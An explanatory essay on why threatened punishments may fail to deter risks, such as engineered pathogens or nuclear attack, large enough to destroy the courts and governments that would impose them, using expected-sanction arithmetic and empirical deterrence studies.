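# Why threatened criminal, trade or military sanctions may fail to deter risks that could destroy the institutions enforcing them

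## The argument and the ideas it uses

Governments discourage dangerous conduct largely by threatening to punish it. A threat works only if the person threatened expects someone to carry it out. For a small class of risks, people may discount the punishment in advance because the harm could destroy the courts, governments or alliances that would impose it. The argument applies to any technology that could do harm on that scale, including engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons.

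Suppose a country licenses laboratories to study engineered pathogens, and a director whose carelessness lets one escape faces ten years in prison. If the escape sickens forty people, inspectors can trace it and a prosecutor can take the director to court. But there may be no inspectors, prosecutors or courts left after an escape that kills most of the population. A director who thinks this through beforehand will expect prison for the small accident but probably not for the large one, even though preventing the large one is the main reason for requiring a licence.

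### Punishment, denial and timing

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty for it. Deterrence by denial makes the act fail, so that nobody gains by trying it. A bank relies on punishment if it counts on the police to jail robbers, and on denial if it builds a vault they cannot open. Denial applies only loosely to accidents, since nobody is trying to cause one. The nearest counterpart is containment, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, which stops a mistake from becoming a disaster.

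Lawyers also classify rules by whether they apply before harm happens (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Licences, inspections and taxes on risky activity apply ex ante. Damages and prosecution for harm done apply ex post, but the threat of them has to influence potential offenders earlier, while they are still deciding what to do.

Legal scholars had already criticized ex post rules for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a reply to the legal scholar Brian Galle, discusses several of these criticisms. One is the judgment-proof problem: a person who cannot pay damages has little reason to fear them. Another is myopia, the tendency to give distant penalties too little weight. The reply defends ex post rules against the myopia criticism, at least in part, and holds that combining ex ante and ex post rules may be the best approach in many situations.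 Collapse of the enforcer is a separate failure. A judgment-proof defendant faces a working court but cannot pay, whereas after a large enough catastrophe the court might no longer exist, even if the defendant were alive, solvent and far-sighted.

The return of Apollo 11 from the Moon in 1969 partly illustrates this. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (Wiener and Hamilton 2025) recounts how public health agencies and leading scientists pressed NASA, the US space agency, to quarantine the astronauts in case they brought back lunar microbes. NASA eventually did so. The crew put on isolation garments before leaving the capsule, then spent several weeks in a mobile quarantine unit and a special laboratory. But containment had already failed at splashdown. The sea was rough and the cabin was heating up, so the recovery team opened the hatch to get the crew out, and the capsule's air escaped.

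If that air had carried an organism capable of wrecking life on Earth, there might have been no court left to try the recovery team. The prospect of a trial probably wouldn't have kept the hatch shut either. Wiener and Hamilton attribute the decision to people giving three identified and celebrated men priority over a remote risk to everyone else. The episode shows how a harm could make later punishment impossible, but it isn't evidence that anyone had worked out that the punishment would never come.

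### Criminal, trade and military sanctions

A sanction is a penalty that somebody imposes on a person, firm or state for breaking a rule. Criminal, trade and military sanctions differ in who imposes them, on whom and in what circumstances.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | On whom | Usual trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal | Courts, on charges that prosecutors bring | Individuals and, in many countries, firms | Proof of an offence, sometimes one that the law defines by the harm it caused |
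| Trade | Governments, alone, in coalitions or under a UN Security Council decision | States, firms and named individuals | A political finding that the target has broken a rule or poses a threat |
| Military | States and alliances | States and armed groups | An armed attack, or the crossing of a line that the threatening state has announced |

Criminal sanctions are mostly fines and imprisonment, and they need more institutional machinery than trade or military sanctions. Somebody has to gather evidence, hold a trial and, for a prison term, run a prison for years afterwards. Even when all of that works, the threat may produce what economists call underdeterrence, in which the expected costs facing an actor are too small to prevent risks that are not worth taking. According to FindLaw's account of the economics of punishment, imprisonment costs society something to impose, so the best prison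 term can deter too little or too much compared with the ideal. Some underdeterrence is therefore ordinary. The argument about catastrophes concerns the additional underdeterrence that arises when a risk could destroy the institutions that enforce the sanctions.

Trade sanctions include bans on buying, selling and lending. Governments can impose them without proving anything to a criminal court, but they still have to learn of the breach. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Kittrie argues that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, is losing its capacity to deter, and discusses weaknesses in its verification before turning to sanctions. Detection can thus fail even while every government is still standing. Governments can also cut off trade while a weapons programme is under way, without waiting for a catastrophe.

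States more often wait until after the harm to carry out military threats. A state that promises to retaliate against a nuclear attack would have to do so with whatever forces and leaders it has left. The difficulty is easiest to see in this case because an attacker may aim at the institutions that would retaliate, whereas a laboratory accident would destroy them only by chance.

### Wiener and the "tragedy of the uncommons"

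Much of the legal argument comes from Jonathan Wiener, a professor of law and environmental policy at Duke University. Its vocabulary goes back to a review of two books, *Collapse*, by the biologist Jared Diamond, and *Catastrophe*, by Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law. Diamond wrote about societies that depleted their forests and other resources. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had described the underlying problem in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons", in which each user of a shared resource has a reason to take too much, and together they ruin it.

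Posner, by contrast, wanted to consider only events that would threaten the survival of all humans or all life on Earth. This excluded the 1918 influenza, which killed 20 to 40 million people. He gave particular attention to a large asteroid collision, abrupt climate change and an attack with an engineered pathogen for which there is no defence. He also examined an accident in a particle accelerator, in which high-energy collisions between particles would produce a "strangelet", a cluster of quarks that converts the Earth into a small lump.

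Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, proposed the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for dangers like these. When a priced resource runs short, its rising price serves as a warning, and people with working markets or governments have time to change their behavior. Posner's catastrophes may give no such warning, "only a sudden, rare, annihilating event". Scientists can at least study the traces of past asteroid strikes, but they cannot do that for strangelets.

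The review makes no argument about punishment. It reports Posner's view that people are psychologically and politically disinclined to take improbable catastrophes seriously, but adds that researchers including Paul Slovic and Elke Weber had found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare and dreaded ones. Its accelerator case still fits the later argument closely, because no prosecutor would be left to charge a physicist who had turned the Earth into a lump. Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion, counting 12 billion present and future lives at a deliberately low $50,000 each. Wiener valued the 6 billion people then alive at $42 quadrillion, using the $7 million per life that US agencies then used. Nobody could pay damages on either scale, so a fine proportional to the harm would fail even if the courts survived.

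Eleven years later, Wiener (2016) added underdeterrence to the account in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, naming it as a source of the neglect of rare catastrophes, alongside the unavailability heuristic and mass numbing. The unavailability heuristic leads people to neglect events that have never happened, or not within memory, because they judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Mass numbing is the failure of sympathy to keep pace with the number of victims, so a billion deaths may move people less than the death of one person whose name and photograph they have seen.

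Wiener and Hamilton later set out the part about sanctions more fully. They write that some harms are so large and so "destructive of institutions" that civil or criminal liability after the event "may not be credible ex ante", and private actors may then take too little care. They apply the same reasoning to governments. A state can seek a remedy from another state for a breach of international law or for damage from a space object, but if the catastrophe could destroy the institutions that would provide a remedy, the prospect of one may have too little influence on states beforehand.

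These causes of neglect work on people in different ways. Numbing and the lack of remembered examples distort how voters, officials and scientists see a risk, whereas underdeterrence affects somebody who sees the situation clearly, including the likely fate of the courts, and draws a selfish conclusion. A laboratory director who has never pictured a civilisation-ending leak has not pictured the collapse of the courts either, so underdeterrence does not explain that director's carelessness. The explanations are therefore partly incompatible in any one person, but a society can suffer from all of them at once, with inattentive legislators writing weak rules for calculating operators.

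The list is also incomplete. The Australian Treasury's (2026) economic analysis of extinction risk gives two reasons for underinvestment in safety. The first is intergenerational externalities, meaning costs that fall on people not yet born. The second is that safety from extinction is a global public good. Every country benefits whether or not it has paid, so each is tempted to let others pay. Both reasons would remain even if courts and other enforcers were certain to survive every disaster.

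Wiener also concluded in 2016 that the best case for acting in advance against rare catastrophes is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty as such. This matters for punishment because legislators ordinarily learn that a penalty is too weak when people ignore it, and then they raise it. They cannot do so after a harm that nobody survives, or that no legislature survives.

Later work extends the comparison with other global risks to artificial intelligence. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, look to climate change policy for lessons about artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. A related paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), recommends that regulators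 revise their rules for new technologies as they learn more. For extreme risks, it also recommends planning around imagined scenarios before any such event has happened. It advises regulators to expect that a technology's operators may respond to a rule by getting around it. Weighing whether a penalty will ever be imposed would be a less visible response of the same kind.

### Five premises and two conclusions

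Wiener and Hamilton state the case about private actors in part of a sentence. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. People who might cause a catastrophe weigh the expected sanction, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of actually suffering it.
2. The sanction comes only after the harm.
3. The harm may leave nobody able or willing to impose the sanction.
4. The people who might cause the harm foresee this.
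5. Nothing else deters them enough.

Each can fail separately. Some people do not weigh sanctions. The men who opened the Apollo hatch were probably thinking about heat and waves, so doubts about a future trial probably had no effect on what they did. Timing depends on how legislators draft the offence. If the offence is the dangerous act itself, a prosecutor can charge someone while the courts still exist.

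The premise about the enforcer covers two situations. Judges and police may be dead or scattered, or they may survive but not want to act, because a punishment that can no longer prevent anything seems a waste of scarce food and fuel. In both situations, the harm itself must cause the failure to enforce. Wiener and Hamilton point out that enforcement in space would be hard anyway, because the distances are vast and settlers on another planet might resist orders from Earth. Those obstacles belong to a different argument, since they would weaken a threat against petty theft on Mars as much as one against catastrophe.

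The effect of a threatened punishment depends on whether people believe the courts would survive to impose it, and they may be wrong. The threat has its full effect on a director who wrongly assumes that the courts would survive, but less effect than the facts warrant on one who wrongly assumes that they would collapse. Other deterrents don't require a court to survive the disaster. The most obvious is that the people who cause a catastrophe may die in it, along with their families. Conscience, professional pride and upcoming inspections also count.

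If the first four premises hold even in part, the threat deters less than it would if the enforcer were sure to survive. The stronger conclusion, that the threat does not deter at all, also requires the potential offender to believe that no outcome of the act could lead to punishment. The laboratory director still has reason to fear prison, because the same carelessness could cause a small leak, for which a prison term is a credible threat. Somebody planning to kill everyone comes closer to believing that punishment is impossible, but a prison term was never likely to stop that person. Wiener and Hamilton draw only the weaker conclusion, writing that later sanctions "may" lack credibility and that their influence "may be inadequate".

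The argument needs the fifth premise to show that people will take too many risks when a threat loses force, but not to show that the threat has lost force. A weakened threat can still be enough to deter people. For example, a director who thinks there is an even chance that the courts would survive may decide that using a cheaper air filter is not worth risking ten years in prison.

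## How a threat weakens when the harm could remove the enforcer

The first four premises of the argument reduce to arithmetic that starts from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit is greater than the benefit of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

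The threat depends on p, the chance of conviction, and f, the punishment expressed in money. A prison term costs the prisoner the forgone earnings plus the value he or she places on lost freedom, so the same term costs a high earner more than a low earner. For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, the threat is worth p × f, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 deters as much as a 1% chance of losing $10,000.

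Becker concluded from this that a government facing risk-neutral offenders could save money on police and courts by convicting very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. A threat meant to deter a catastrophe also carries a low chance of punishment, but no government chose that low chance to save money, and a heavier punishment may not be available to make up for it.

### The expected sanction

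A harm-triggered sanction is one that an enforcer imposes only once the harm has occurred. For sanctions of this kind, Becker's single chance of conviction breaks into several separate chances:

expected sanction = h × d × s × w × a × F

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| h | The chance that the act causes the harm |
| d | Detection: the chance that somebody traces the harm to the actor and can prove it |
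| s | Enforcement survival: the chance that, after the harm, some institution is still able to impose the sanction |
| w | Willingness: the chance that this institution chooses to impose it |
| a | The chance that the actor is still alive (or, for a company, still in existence) to suffer it |
| F | The size of the sanction, as a cost to the actor in money |

Each chance must be calculated given that the earlier conditions for punishment are met, because the outcomes tend to go together. Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of sparing both the courts and the actor and a 50% chance of destroying both. The chance that both survive is 50%, and a is 100% because the actor always survives when the courts do. Treating the two outcomes as independent would mean multiplying 50% by 50% to get 25%, which would make the threat look weaker than it is.

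These probabilities are all the actor's own estimates. An actor who puts h at zero expects no sanction, however sturdy the courts are, so the threat also fails when the actor doesn't believe in the risk.

Suppose a company can gain $50 million by skipping a precaution, but skipping it creates a 1% chance of a disaster for which the sanction would cost the company $10 billion. If punishment is certain to follow the disaster, the expected sanction is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. This is twice the gain, so a risk-neutral company takes the precaution. If the company instead believes the enforcer has a 30% chance of surviving the disaster, with everything else unchanged, the expected sanction drops to $30 million and the company skips the precaution. The tipping point is a 50% chance of survival, where the expected sanction equals the gain.

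A legislature could try to restore deterrence by raising the penalty. If enforcement has a 30% chance of surviving the disaster, the penalty would have to exceed about $16.7 billion, which is $50 million divided by 0.3%. If the company also sees an 80% chance that investigators trace the disaster to it, a 70% chance that the surviving authorities act and a 90% chance that it still exists, the expected sanction under the existing penalty falls to about $15 million, and the penalty needed rises to about $33 billion.

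A penalty of that size may not exist, because a company cannot lose more than everything it owns and a prison term ends at the prisoner's death. If the company is worth $12 billion, a $16.7 billion fine can cost it at most $12 billion.

The $16.7 billion also assumes risk neutrality. Becker showed that for people who like risk, a fall in the chance of punishment weakens deterrence more than an equal percentage rise in the penalty strengthens it. The reverse holds for people who dislike risk, so a somewhat smaller penalty would deter them. Risk neutrality is a reasonable default for companies. Trout (2025) treats firms as typically risk-neutral in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of whether insurers could make AI developers more careful.

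### Why a larger harm can carry a smaller expected sanction

Larger harms usually carry larger penalties, but they also make the courts less likely to survive to impose them. The expected sanction therefore rises with the harm while the courts are safe, and can fall once the harm threatens them. The table below shows this for a company with $10 billion in assets that is liable for all the harm it causes. Each harm has a 1% chance of occurring, and the survival figures are invented to show the pattern.

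| Harm | Most the company can pay | Enforcement survival | Expected harm | Expected sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 99% | $100 million | $99 million |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 95% | $1 billion | $95 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 70% | $10 billion | $70 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | 30% | $100 billion | $30 million |
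| $100 trillion | $10 billion | 2% | $1 trillion | $2 million |

The company goes ahead for a gain of $50 million when the possible harm is $1 billion. Society has no reason to object, because the gain is larger than the expected harm. The threat deters the company when the possible harm is from $10 billion to $1 trillion. It fails at $10 trillion, even though the expected harm is then 2,000 times the gain.

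The expected sanction peaks where a slightly larger harm would raise the penalty and lower the enforcer's chance of survival by the same percentage. In this table the peak comes at a $10 billion harm, because the company then runs out of money and its penalty stops growing. If the company had unlimited funds, the expected sanction would keep rising for much larger harms, reaching $7 billion for a $1 trillion harm and $30 billion for a $10 trillion harm, before falling to $20 billion for a $100 trillion harm. Limited assets and failing courts together therefore weaken the threat more than either would alone.

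The dollar value of a harm is only a rough guide to whether enforcement will survive it. COVID-19 caused trillions of dollars in losses, according to *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh on the Australian Treasury ministers' website. Yet courts in most countries kept working. The same loss concentrated in one small country could destroy its legal system.

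Suppose a company is choosing between two designs for a plant. The leaky design has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion harm, for which the courts would make the company pay in full. The explosive design has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion harm, which would destroy every court able to hear the case. The leaky design's expected harm and expected sanction are both $50 million. The explosive design's expected harm is $10 billion, 200 times as much, but its expected sanction is zero.

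The company would accept up to $50 million in extra building costs to get the explosive design, so the law pushes it towards the greater danger. The law also discourages some safety measures. A containment dome that reduced the explosive plant's worst accident from $1 trillion to $1 billion would save society almost $10 billion in expected harm. But the courts would then survive the accident, exposing the company to an expected penalty of $10 million, so if it considered only penalties, it would refuse the dome even if it were free.

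The same carelessness can usually cause either a small accident or a large one. The expected sanction for an act is the sum of the sanctions for each possible outcome, weighted by their probabilities. A plant with a 5% chance of the $1 billion harm and a 1% chance of the $1 trillion harm has an expected sanction of $50 million, all of it from the smaller harm, and an expected harm of $10.05 billion. The owner has some reason to be careful, but the expected sanction is only about 0.5% of the expected harm.

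One way to close the gap is to add the missing penalty to the small accident. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes this for harms that are too large to insure or to compensate in practice. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, after smaller AI accidents that share some causes with the uninsurable ones. The author concedes that developers might learn to prevent the smaller accidents while doing little about the catastrophe, and would therefore tie the award to how far the same precautions reduce both. A more basic obstacle is that hardly any company could pay the damages. In the plant example, covering $10 billion of expected harm through an accident with a 5% chance would take an extra $200 billion each time.

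### Losing the court and lacking the money

The concern that an offender may be unable to pay is much older than the concern that the court may no longer exist. Shavell (1986) modeled the older problem formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer owns assets worth y and can spend x on care, which reduces the chance p(x) of an accident that would cause a loss L larger than y. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. But the injurer can lose only y, so a risk-neutral injurer who is liable for every accident minimizes x + p(x)y and spends too little on care. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell proved that injurers with few enough assets take no care, and that above that level care increases with wealth.

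The same shortage of assets distorts the decision to take up a dangerous activity. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would not have to pay for most of those losses.

Shavell also found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, in which an injurer who took proper care owes nothing. Suppose a $1,200 safety device cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 5% to 2%. It saves $3,000 in expected harm, so it is worth buying. An injurer who has $30,000 and must pay for every accident would save only $900 (3% of $30,000) with the device, so the injurer doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule, buying the device removes the whole 5% chance of losing $30,000, which is worth $1,500, so the injurer buys it.

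This advantage is easily lost. If the injurer expects only half of such cases to reach a working court, the $1,500 falls to $750 and he does not buy the device. A requirement to prove causation has a similar effect. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that a negligent injurer can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. Here that is true of two accidents in five, which brings the benefit of the device back down to $900.

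Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's main finding is that injurers who cannot pay differ from those who never come to court, whom they call disappearing defendants. Earlier economists had treated the two as interchangeable. A shortage of money caps the penalty, while the chance of never reaching court reduces the average penalty by the same proportion whatever its size. A company with $10 billion pays in full for a $1 billion harm but only a tenth of a $100 billion harm. A company with unlimited money and a 30% chance of facing trial expects to pay 30% of both.

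When an accident could destroy the courts, the threatened penalty is reduced by a proportion that depends on the size of the accident. The courts would survive a small accident and punish it in full, so the threat against small accidents is not weakened. A large enough accident would leave no court to impose any penalty, whereas a company that lacks the money to pay a penalty in full still stands to lose everything it has.

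Shavell lists remedies for cases where people have too few assets for the threat of liability to make them careful. Lawmakers can require a minimum level of assets for anyone entering a dangerous business, or make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. These measures give a court more to collect, but they don't help if there is no court left to collect it. Shavell also suggested criminal liability. Prison can punish people who have no money, but imprisoning anyone after a catastrophe would still require judges and guards, just as collecting a fine would require a court.

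Direct safety regulation is enforced before the harm occurs, so it can help both when a company couldn't pay for the harm and when the courts wouldn't survive it. Shavell saw it as limited because the regulator has to know what to require, and because a company that follows all the rules still pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it may do too much of the activity. Compulsory insurance and bonds can also make a company pay beforehand.

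The standard remedy for defendants who often escape court is to multiply the penalty for those who do not. If 30% of cases reach judgment, courts would charge three and a third times the harm. In the earlier example, the sanction would have to rise from $10 billion to about $33 billion to restore the full $100 million of expected cost. This remedy can fail when the defendant cannot pay the larger sanction.

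Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan found cases in which the two failures partly cancel out. A court cannot take money already spent on safety, so an injurer facing bankruptcy effectively pays less for precautions and may even take too many. This discount is negligible for rare disasters. With a 1% chance of an accident that would take everything the injurer has, a dollar of precaution effectively costs 99 cents. If the court has only a 30% chance of surviving the accident, that dollar effectively costs 99.7 cents.

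Legislatures sometimes limit how much a company must pay for the harm it causes. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which capped an onshore facility's liability at $350 million. Such a cap weakens the threat even when the company could afford to pay more and the courts are secure.

### What the actor loses without any court

The arithmetic so far has left out the actor's own losses, which bear on the fifth premise, that nothing else deters enough. Besides killing the people who caused it, a disaster may wreck their factories or wipe out their customers. If L now stands for that private loss, the company in the first example takes the precaution when h × (s × F + L) exceeds its gain, with detection, willingness and its own survival still certain. At 30% enforcement survival, the threatened sanction is worth $30 million. If the company expects a disaster to cost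 it $3 billion, that adds 1% of $3 billion, or another $30 million. The total of $60 million exceeds the $50 million gain, so the company is deterred again even though the legal threat is as weak as before.

Adding the two losses works only if the company could bear both. If $10 billion is all it has, and the disaster destroys $3 billion of that, a surviving court can take only the remaining $7 billion. The company then loses $10 billion in the 30% of disasters after which the courts still work and $3 billion in the other 70%. That averages $5.1 billion, and 1% of that is $51 million, which is still enough to deter the company, by a margin of $1 million.

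Death also lowers the factor a, because a dead offender cannot go to prison. But most people would rather go to prison than die, so a low chance of surviving the disaster weakens the legal threat without making the act any more attractive. The troubling case is an actor who expects to survive the collapse of the courts in reasonable comfort, perhaps in another country or a well-stocked shelter.

Help from others can also reduce a firm's own losses. Trout lists "charity hazard", the expectation of a government bailout, among the reasons firms take too little care. A bailout requires a government with money to spend, so firms can more plausibly expect one after a severe disaster than after a total collapse.

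Even a large private loss is usually a small part of the total loss. The rest falls on people other than the decision-maker, and economists call it an externality. The $3 billion loss in the example restores deterrence because the gain is only $50 million. If the gain were $200 million, the company would go ahead whether the disaster would cost the rest of the world $10 billion or $100 trillion, because greater harm to others does not by itself increase the company's own loss.

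Published figures allow a rough comparison between an owner's expected loss and everyone's when the harm is measured in lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world population to stay under 9 billion until 2035. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, value preventing one expected death at about $9 million, based on people's decisions about smaller risks. Suppose an owner's gamble has a 1% chance of killing 5 billion of 9 billion people, and the owner is as exposed as anyone. The owner then has about a 0.56% chance of dying, an expected cost of $50,000 at $9 million a life. The expected cost to everybody is $450 trillion.

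Fear of death may restrain a company's employees more than its owners. An owner who stood to gain $50 million would have to value his or her own life at $9 billion before that fear outweighed the money. Some might, since the $9 million figure reflects ordinary people's choices about much smaller risks, and a rich person may want far more. A manager with a $500,000 bonus would need to value survival at only $90 million to refuse, and anyone who cares about a family has more than one life at stake.

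Governments bear a larger share of the harm than individuals do. Shulman and Thornley, relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying within ten years in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They argue that the US government should spend much more on prevention even if it counts only people alive today. A government that reasoned this way would still ignore the deaths of foreigners, who make up about 96% of the world's population. Leigh describes the same problem with new technologies, where firms and states collect much of the benefit but bear a fraction of the possible loss.

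Viscusi and Zeckhauser classify catastrophes by whether the people who cause them also suffer from them. They call climate change a "commons catastrophe", because most people emit greenhouse gases and everybody is exposed to the results. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill was an "external catastrophe", in which an oil company imposed losses on people who had little or no part in causing it. A leak of an engineered pathogen would be a mixture of the two, because the laboratory's staff would probably be among the first to fall ill, but almost all the victims would never have heard of the laboratory.

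They also observe that no payment can make up for being killed, and conclude that policy should concentrate on preventing deaths, usually by deterring whoever creates the risk. Damages that fail to deter a factory fire can at least pay to rebuild the factory, but a penalty that fails to deter mass deaths can accomplish little afterwards.

### Groups that want the catastrophe

All of this assumes that the actor wants to avoid the disaster. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, examined groups that do not. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed thirteen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to set off an apocalyptic war from which its leader would emerge as a new Christ. A radical environmental group called RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few of its own revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe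 three sets of beliefs that could lead a group to seek such a disaster: that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, that nature can flourish only without people or their civilisation, and that ending all human life would be a kindness because it would end suffering. They know of no group that has explicitly adopted the third.

Such a group counts the harm as a gain, and may also see little loss to itself. The members of RISE expected to be among the survivors, and believers in a coming paradise may regard their own deaths as a way to reach it. The fear of dying in the disaster may therefore not deter such people, though it could stop a careless company.

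The threat of prison was never likely to deter such people, even where courts are strong. It still has some influence on those around them, such as suppliers and half-hearted recruits, who may expect the plot to fail and the police to come. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that an existential attack would currently be much harder for one person than for a group, and that in most cases all of the group's members would have to share the motive.

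The main protection has been that these groups lacked the means. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though they expect advances in biotechnology to reduce the skill required. Leigh reports a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total, and concludes that capability was the limiting factor. Leigh also cites Yassif, Korol and Kane, who argue that restricting capability is central for non-state groups, but that incentives matter just as much for states. A government can often get around controls on materials and expertise, but it has a population and territory to lose.

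## How people respond to punishment that may never come

Expected-sanction calculations assume that people weigh a punishment by how likely it is, and that they can tell in advance when no institution may be left to impose it. Research on ordinary criminals and polluting firms supports the first assumption fairly well. It applies to the second only by analogy, because the courts and police were never in danger in nearly all the cases studied.

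### Certainty, severity and speed

Criminologists describe a threatened punishment by its certainty, severity and speed. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed the evidence and found that putting more police on the streets, or deploying them differently, consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) focused on twenty years of economics research and called the evidence for deterrence mixed. It found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

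Tyler (2024) ranks the certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last as deterrents. The ranking of speed is open to dispute. In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin points out that delaying a fine always benefits the person who owes it, but someone facing prison may rationally prefer to serve the sentence sooner.

Real offenders don't seem to weigh the certainty and severity of punishment equally, as Becker's risk-neutral offender would. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a one-page bulletin drawn from Nagin's work, warns that even draconian punishment deters little when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. If the same holds for catastrophes, a legislature that raises penalties to make up for doubtful enforcement will deter less than Becker's formula predicts. Large companies may calculate more like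 Becker's offender than burglars do, so it is less certain that the warning applies to them.

In this research, certainty mainly means the chance of getting caught, which is only one of the probabilities that determine the expected sanction. The expected sanction also depends on what condition the courts will be in after a disaster, which nobody can observe beforehand the way a burglar can see a patrol car.

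Nagin's chapter also suggests that certainty matters more than severity partly because getting caught brings censure from other people, however long the sentence is. Even if a disaster destroyed the courts, survivors who knew who had caused it could shun that person or do worse, so the prospect of getting caught might still have some deterrent effect. That would depend on someone tracing the disaster to its cause.

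### A pardon in Italy and an arrest in Denmark

In July 2006 the Italian parliament passed a collective pardon to relieve overcrowded prisons. It took three years off most sentences for crimes committed before that May, and the number of prisoners fell overnight from 60,710 to 38,847. Anyone pardoned who offended again within five years and received a new sentence of more than two years would have to serve the pardoned time as well.

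Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009) point out in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* that this condition exposed similar people to different threats. Suppose two men were serving equal sentences, but one had entered prison earlier and had one year left, while the other had two. If each committed a robbery after release that carried ten years, the first would face 11 years and the second 12. Among people with the same original sentence, the difference depended only on the date they entered prison, which was close to random.

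In a study of 20,950 former inmates, 11.5% returned to prison within about seven months. Each extra month of suspended sentence lowered the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points. Among people with equal original sentences, 12.9% of those with less suspended time than the median returned, compared with 10.2% of those with more. The second group had about 11 more months of suspended time on average.

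Each extra month of suspended sentence also meant one month less served, so the estimate combines the effects of both. Drago and colleagues calculate that, if time served does not affect reoffending, a 25% longer expected sentence would reduce reoffending over seven months by about 18%.

That is good evidence that many offenders weigh a future penalty, and it suggests a larger role for severity than the reviews do. The findings are easier to reconcile for long sentences. The modest effect Nagin reported was for sentences that were already long, and Drago and colleagues found hardly any response among people whose original sentence exceeded 69 months. They took this as a sign that the more dangerous inmates are not deterred. The pardon also excluded terrorists and mafia members, so the study provides no evidence about the offenders who most resemble somebody planning a mass killing.

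Some other groups respond weakly too. Drago and colleagues cite research by Lee and McCrary on young Americans, whose offending barely changed when they turned 18, even though the sentence they could expect jumped at that age. The leading explanation was poor self-control.

Crime rose in Italy after the pardon, but this alone does not show that deterrence weakened, as prison had been preventing crime by keeping offenders locked up. Buonanno and Raphael estimate that each year of imprisonment had prevented 14 to 18 crimes this way, chiefly thefts and robberies. Their estimate rises to between 17 and 21 when they account for the deterrent effect that Drago and colleagues found, because the threat of serving the suspended time kept some released prisoners from offending. The pardon also did not change the chance of enforcement, since released prisoners had no reason to think that Italy's courts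 would soon stop functioning.

Denmark had no regular police force from September 1944, when the German occupiers arrested much of the Danish police, until the liberation the following May. Robbery and theft surged, and criminologists often cite this as evidence that police normally deter such crimes. War and shortages probably contributed to the surge too.

The Danish case resembles a catastrophe in that the enforcer was gone while the offenders remained. But the thieves could see that the police were gone, and their thefts hadn't caused it. A laboratory director deciding whether to skip a precaution would have to foresee the collapse of a legal system that is working normally that day, and recognize that skipping the precaution might cause it.

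### Firms that could leave the bill to somebody else

Firms can sometimes foresee that they will be bankrupt before they have to pay for a harm. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies this among oil and gas producers in Texas. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater. Some owners dissolved their firms and left the state to plug the wells. An earlier version of the research, in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015), reports that Texas failed to collect about two thirds of the penalties it imposed for breaches of oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002, most often because the company had closed and had no assets.

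A firm with a clean record could once satisfy the state by paying a "Good Guy Fee" of $100 a year. A law passed in 2001 abolished that option and required producers to post a bond, which most did by paying an insurer to cover environmental costs they might leave behind. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. Renewal months depend on when a firm first applied, so otherwise similar firms came under the rule at different times.

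Many small firms left the industry. In the online appendix, Boomhower reports exit rates for firms that had been producing since before 1997:

| Firms | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The number of unplugged wells that departing firms abandoned each month fell from about 16 to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

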